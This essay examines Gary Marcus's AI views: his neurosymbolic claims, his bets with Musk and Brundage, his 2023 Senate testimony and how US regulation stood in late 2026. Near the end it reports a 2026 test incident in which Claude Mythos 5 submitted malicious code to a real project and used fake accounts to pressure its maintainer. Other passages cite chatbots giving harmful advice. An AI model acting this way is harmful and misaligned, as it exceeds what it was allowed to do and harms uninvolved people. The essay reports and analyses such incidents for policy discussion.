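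It was sound as evidence about image generators. Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) had 178 people judge whether DALL·E 3's pictures matched prompts with negations, numbers and relations, such as a potato under a spoon. Agreement that they matched did not reliably reach 50% for any of the three kinds of prompt. In March 2025 a reader commented on the Language Log post *Another elephant in the room* that Microsoft's Copilot had drawn a tiny elephant, apologized, and drawn a bigger one.

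The prompt is now so famous that an image generator drawing an empty room would prove little. Repeating Conwell's test on the image generators of late 2026 would be more useful, because it covers many kinds of prompts where developers have had less reason to fix failures.

### The Tesla and the jet

As listeners remember it, Marcus argued that the car drove into a jet because nothing in its training had led it to expect one there. A driving system isn't a chatbot, so this is an analogy, but it illustrates a case outside the training data well. One listener concluded that such cars "cannot be made reliable".

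Marcus has been more careful. In 2023 he published an essay in his newsletter with a headline saying that self-driving cars "still haven't earned their stripes". But according to Manifold's list of his predictions, he expects driverless taxi rides to be common in 2029, though available in fewer than half of the world's major cities.

Driverless cars could be safe enough for that and still go wrong in strange cases. People cause many crashes in ordinary traffic because they are tired, drunk or looking at a phone, so a car that handles ordinary traffic very well can make some odd mistakes and still crash less often than people do. The jet is therefore better evidence about how such a car's software works than about how often the car will crash.

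### Where did the gains come from?

Marcus's strongest defense is that AI improved because developers took his advice. He made this argument in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), and again about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026). Leaked source code showed that Claude Code contains a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, much of it ordinary if-then rules. Marcus counts this as classical symbolic AI, along with any system in which a model runs code. In a May 2026 post on X, he called the trend "absolute vindication" of 30 years of argument.

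Marcus has a point, since companies did stop relying on size alone, and a model that can run a program or test its own work avoids many mistakes. He had argued since 2022 that scaling would bring diminishing returns, and the headline of his February 2025 column in Fortune was that pure scaling "has failed to produce AGI".

But "neurosymbolic" is used very broadly here. A commenter under the Claude Code essay pointed out that companies had wrapped GPT-3 in simple text-matching rules years earlier. If putting if-then rules around a model makes a hybrid, the chatbots Marcus criticized in 2023 were hybrids too, and the label can't explain why the newer ones are so much better. Marcus himself calls Claude Code a starting point, with better knowledge, reasoning and world models still to come.

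The mathematics also fits the other reading, that successors to the networks Marcus criticized have become far more capable. Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, and a proof checker only tests proofs that something else has come up with. Leech and colleagues report that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which rules out a swarm of thousands of agents. They estimate very roughly that this computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to find new uses for the ideas in these papers, and as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, a neural network came up with those ideas.

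Checkers may still have mattered a lot during training, because they can grade unlimited practice problems without mistakes. To find out how much, a company could train the same model again without Lean or code and compare the two versions. Without that experiment, the evidence favors a mixed account in which most of the new ideas come from the network and exact tools make it more reliable.

Marcus also defends his position by arguing that AI agents are unreliable. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete, and in 2026 Marcus objected that its graph shows the length at which they succeed half the time, and only in software. That's a fair warning to anyone who wants to leave an agent alone with something important, but it understates the result. If a task has 500 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent needs a 99.86% chance of getting each step right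 to succeed half the time.

### The 2030 forecast and the bets

Marcus complained on air that AI had become too narrow. In the passage New Savanna transcribed, he estimated that about 95% of people in the field were using the transformer. He also predicted that by 2030 they would wish they had tried other things sooner.

The complaint about narrowness doesn't depend on whether transformers work, since a field can neglect good ideas while its favorite one succeeds. The forecast has about three years left and looks weaker than it did in 2024, because systems built on the favored design, or something close to it, are now producing new mathematics. It's also hard to judge, because both sides will claim they were right if the best systems of 2030 are transformers surrounded by symbolic tools.

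Marcus has made more definite bets. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his AGI forecast in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. When Musk later predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, Marcus offered another bet, which Marcus would very likely have won. Marcus describes this bet, and an investor's proposal to raise it to $10 million, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*.

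The bet that still matters is with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed the terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same with a new novel.
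3. Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays in the same way.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries in the same way.
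10. Turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form a computer can check.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, however, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

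That forecast came before the mathematics of 2026, which makes the tenth task look very achievable and gives Brundage a case on the ninth. But he can miss only two tasks and still win. If the judges turn down the books and the screenplays, he needs everything else on the list, including "reliably" bug-free code. The bet remains open, and Marcus hasn't changed his view. Anadolu Agency's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* (7 December 2026) reports that he told a conference in Dubai that AGI won't arrive in 2027 and that current systems still lack reliability and deep understanding.

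## Why did Marcus want strict rules for systems he thought weak?

Early in the episode, Wright and Marcus discussed an apparent paradox in Marcus's views. If language models are as weak as he thinks, it isn't obvious why people should fear them or why governments should regulate them strictly. His answer to Wright is available only in the recording, but he had answered the question in writing almost a year earlier.

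### Weak systems with a lot of power

Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, an essay from March 2023, distinguished two dangers. "AGI risk" comes from superintelligent machines that people can't control, and he didn't expect those soon. "MAI risk" comes from "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but has a great many users and growing access to the outside world. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An LLM makes mistakes that its makers can neither predict nor rule out.
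2. A company can offer it to 100 million people, and connect it to websites and other software, without any outside check.
3. The damage a system can do depends on how much power people give it as well as on its intelligence.
4. So an unintelligent system can do serious damage, and somebody independent should examine it before it gets that power.

For the third step, Marcus points out that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. More users also means more harmful answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful and each user asks one question a day. A million users would get 100 harmful answers a day, and 100 million users would get 10,000.

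The second step is about companies, and Marcus's example was Microsoft. In February 2023 its new chatbot, known as Sydney, advised the journalist Kevin Roose to get a divorce. Marcus had predicted that such systems would go wrong, but he expected Microsoft to withdraw Sydney for a while, and the company didn't. He later told the Senate that this was why he stopped writing mainly about technical questions and turned to policy.

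Calling these systems weak and wanting strict rules for them is mostly consistent, because a system can be weak in some ways and capable in others. A chatbot that gets facts wrong may still write very fluently, and a propagandist doesn't mind if the text is false. But this argument supports rules about releasing AI to the public much better than rules about building it, because a mediocre system that stays in the laboratory has little power.

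### How he ranked the risks

In his 2023 writing and interviews, Marcus treated near-term harm as certain, catastrophe as possible and human extinction as unlikely. He told TechCrunch in the week of his Senate appearance that current AI threatened democracy but would not annihilate humanity. In an interview that Taipei Times (2023) published the next month, he said he wasn't very concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios weren't concrete. He was more worried that people were building systems they couldn't control well.

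His catastrophic scenarios mostly involve people misusing AI. In the March essay he cited a Europol report on how criminals could use LLMs for fraud, propaganda and terrorism. He suggested that such terrorism, combined with mass propaganda, could lead to nuclear war or the deliberate spread of a pathogen worse than covid-19. He had floated a 1% chance in a tweet, which he called just a thought experiment, but he insisted the real figure wasn't zero.

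Marcus explained why he thought extinction unlikely in a 2023 discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson transcribed in *Will AI Destroy Us?*. He argued that killing every human is hard because some people live in Antarctica and some would survive any given pathogen. That's a reasonable argument about pandemics, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, who was describing a machine much smarter than people that builds so many power plants that the Earth becomes too hot for humans. Marcus's better reply was that nobody has shown that such a machine would have goals like that by default.

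Marcus never dismissed the long-term risks. Four days after the Senate hearing, Mounk's podcast, The Good Fight, released an interview with him, *Will Humanity Survive AI?* (Mounk, 2023). According to the show notes, he believed both that the industry was on the wrong path to superintelligence and that superior AI might eventually pose a serious threat to humanity. In the March essay he called LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for technology that might be harder to control. He was still using the phrase in December 2025, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), and he added that nobody can really align LLMs, or get them to do what people intend.

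This ranking is by likelihood and timing, and Marcus refused to treat it as a ranking of what deserves attention. When a Google researcher asked where AI belonged on a list of the world's dangers, he replied that car accidents kill fewer people than cancer, but nobody concludes we should drop seatbelt laws.

### What he told the Senate

Marcus testified on 16 May 2023 to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified beside him. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Marcus named these harms among others:

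- **Manipulation.** Outsiders would use persuasive lies to affect elections, and insiders would use them to manipulate markets. Chatbots could also shift people's opinions without anyone intending it. He attached a Wall Street Journal article about this and an unpublished study in which opinionated language models changed users' views.
- **False accusations.** A chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that didn't exist. Marcus added that defendants were starting to dismiss genuine evidence as invented.
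- **Dangerous advice.** One model seemed to have played a role in a person's suicide. Another told a user posing as a 13-year-old girl how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man.
- **Security.** Auto-GPT, a program that outsiders had built after OpenAI released its ChatGPT plugins, gave a model access to the internet and to source code.

Most of this evidence is single cases, which prove that a failure can happen but not how often. The study of users' views is better evidence, although other scientists hadn't yet reviewed it.

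Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Marcus gave three:

1. A safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines.
2. A nimble agency that monitors AI before and after release and has the authority to call products back.
3. Funding for research on AI safety, including systems that can reason about what they are doing.

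He told another senator that the US probably needed a Cabinet-level organization for AI. He also wanted an international agency focused on AI safety, which he compared in his opening statement to CERN, the physics laboratory that many countries run together.

In June he sent the senators more detailed written answers. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) proposed that a company planning a large release should have to present a "safety case", an argument that the system is safe enough, to outside experts who could demand more data. A small release for research might need only registration. He also called for audits after release, access to the systems for independent scientists, disclosure of training data, and liability for indirect harm, such as criminals using a company's tools to mass-produce misinformation. He wanted companies to use copyrighted work only if its owners opted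 in. After perhaps three years, any system that couldn't identify and pay its sources would lose legal access to all copyrighted material.

The comparison with medicines is useful but incomplete, because a drug trial tests one product against one condition, while people use a chatbot for almost everything. Senator Mazie Hirono made a similar point when she said the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. An agency also can't recall a model once a company has published its weights, because anyone can keep a copy. Marcus knew this, and he told TechCrunch that Meta had been "a little bit careless" in letting its LLaMA model out.

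At the hearing, Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, strictest for the riskiest, and didn't think a new agency was necessary. Senator Josh Hawley expected the industry to capture any agency and preferred to let injured people sue. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits as one tool, but he said they can take a decade and work poorly against a foreign actor who produces billions of pieces of misinformation. He shared the fear of capture, and warned that heavy rules could keep out small companies while changing little else. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, thought companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked enough money and scientists. Blumenthal's warning is the most serious one for Marcus's plan, which depends on experts who can judge a safety case.

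### The pause letter

In March 2023 Marcus signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of powerful technology. The letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus recalls that he endorsed it despite some concerns.

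When Hawley asked Marcus about the letter, Marcus said he took it "spiritually, not literally". He wanted developers to hold back wide deployment until they had good safety cases, but he didn't think they needed to stop training the next model. He had signed to draw attention to the problem. When Senator Cory Booker said nobody was going to pause, Marcus agreed. His answer is consistent with his argument about power, but it's an awkward defense of a letter that mainly asked for a pause in training.

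Blumenthal worried that rivals abroad would keep working during any pause. Marcus answered that research could keep up with them while companies limited new products to a million or ten million users instead of a billion. This answer is good but incomplete, because companies pay for much of their research with money from customers, or from investors who expect customers, so limiting deployment would slow research too.

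### Would a tax slow AI down?

A tax on AI seems to have come up when Wright and Marcus discussed whether anyone can or should slow AI down, and Wright probably suggested or at least defended it. A listener commenting at Nonzero listed things Wright had got wrong "in this conversation", including a slowdown and a US tax on AI. The listener doesn't quote Wright or mention what Marcus thought of the idea.

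The listener objected, first, that a US tax would drive AI research abroad. That depends on what the government taxes. Companies could avoid a tax on research done in the US by moving the research, but they could avoid a tax on AI services sold to Americans only by giving up American customers. The government could also collect the tax through chips. Wright (2024), in *Sam Altman’s Big, Bad Idea*, published three days after the recording, noted that training a big LLM takes tens of thousands of chips and that one American company, NVIDIA, dominated the business. Altman had told the Senate that control over chips gives the US a way to set standards other countries would have to follow. This advantage may not last, because other countries have a strong reason to make their own chips.

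The second objection was that big companies would just pay, but a 25% tax on computing would still mean that a company with a fixed budget could buy only 80% as much (1 ÷ 1.25). Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, opposes such a tax because of what it would do to economic output, but accepts that it would slow automation. However, if a company doubles its spending on computing every year, a 25% tax puts it only about four months behind where it would have been. A tax would have to be very high, or keep rising, to cause a longer delay.

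The listener also feared that a tax would push AI further into the hands of big companies. Exempting small users of computing would avoid much of this. Given Marcus's concerns, a stronger objection is that a tax on computing falls equally on a model that helps find medicines and one that runs scams. Making companies liable for harm comes closer to what he wants. In his 2024 book, which he discussed with Hendrix in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (2024), he complained that AI companies expect the public to absorb the damage from their products "without them paying a nickel".

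If national measures push AI development elsewhere, an international agreement is the obvious remedy, and Wright argues for international governance in *The God Test*. That position is natural for Wright, who also wrote *Nonzero*. Two countries may each race because the other does, even though both would be safer if both slowed down, so both gain from a deal that each can check. The same listener called global governance "always impractical". At the Senate hearing, Altman answered this kind of doubt by pointing to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Marcus thought that companies might also prefer one set of rules to 190, but when a senator asked how an international body would get its authority, he said the question was over his pay grade.

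Such plans become frightening when they have to be enforced. In the discussion that Aaronson transcribed, Yudkowsky proposed putting all chips capable of training AI into licensed, monitored data centers, and was willing to destroy a rogue country's data center by force. Aaronson worried about causing a catastrophe while trying to prevent one. Marcus also thought it was much too early for bombing, but he wanted governments to start drafting treaties before they needed them.

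### Criticism from both sides

Yudkowsky complains that people who work on present harms solve little problems because they can't solve the big one, and that the little solutions won't scale. If AI could do no more harm than social media, he would go ahead with it and enjoy the benefits. Marcus's proposals do have a gap, because a review before wide release comes too late if a model is already dangerous during training or while only its developer is using it. His monitoring agency and treaty might cover that case, but he described both only in outline.

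Critics on the other side think talk of catastrophe is the distraction. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Lajoie and Sridhar, objects to the focus on a rogue superintelligence. When a colleague asked Marcus whether the pause letter would create unjustified fears of this kind, he replied that there is enough risk to go around. Both kinds of risk do deserve concern, but legislators have limited time and have to choose. At the Senate hearing, at least, talk of catastrophe didn't displace present harms. Near the end, Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk".

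An incident in July 2026 shows how much the two kinds of risk overlap. During a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). Anthropic notes that the model had internet access and that its safeguards against cyberattacks were off (*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, October 2026).

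Marcus had told the senators to worry about internet access, so the incident supports his view that a system's power matters. It fits less well with his 2023 explanation of the danger, that nobody knew how to build a system that understands harm in the full sense. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often classified such an attack as harmful when asked separately. So ignorance of the harm can't be the whole explanation. The behavior is closer to what Yudkowsky fears, a system that can recognize what people want and still does something else. The incident also happened during testing, before any review of the kind Marcus proposed would have finished.

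### What became of his proposals

More than three years after the hearing, the US has adopted only parts of Marcus's plan, mostly through state laws. The Paypers (November 2026) describes two of the main ones in *New York RAISE Act*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours for such reports. Illinois has gone further on audits, as Morrison Foerster (July 2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

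Congress has passed none of the three main federal proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them.

| Marcus's proposal in 2023 | Position in the US in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety review before wide release | The state laws require published safety frameworks instead; the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model |
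| National agency with recall power | All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models |
| Independent audits | Illinois will require them every year from 2028 |
| Liability for harm | The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| International agency | None of these laws or bills would create one |

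The state laws focus on the largest developers and on serious incidents. They seem to leave out much of what Marcus put first in 2023, such as bad medical advice and political lies. However, ordinary law already covers some harms, including discrimination in lending, as Montgomery told the Senate Judiciary Committee.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to Marcus's main proposal, but it would apply to different systems. Marcus wanted a review of anything a company planned to offer to about 100 million people, regardless of its capability. The bill's requirement depends on how advanced a model is. This is closer to Altman's suggestion at the hearing to license models above some threshold of capability or computing power. Under the bill, an unreliable chatbot with a huge audience but no advanced abilities, the "mediocre AI" of Marcus's essay, could still reach the public without anyone's approval.
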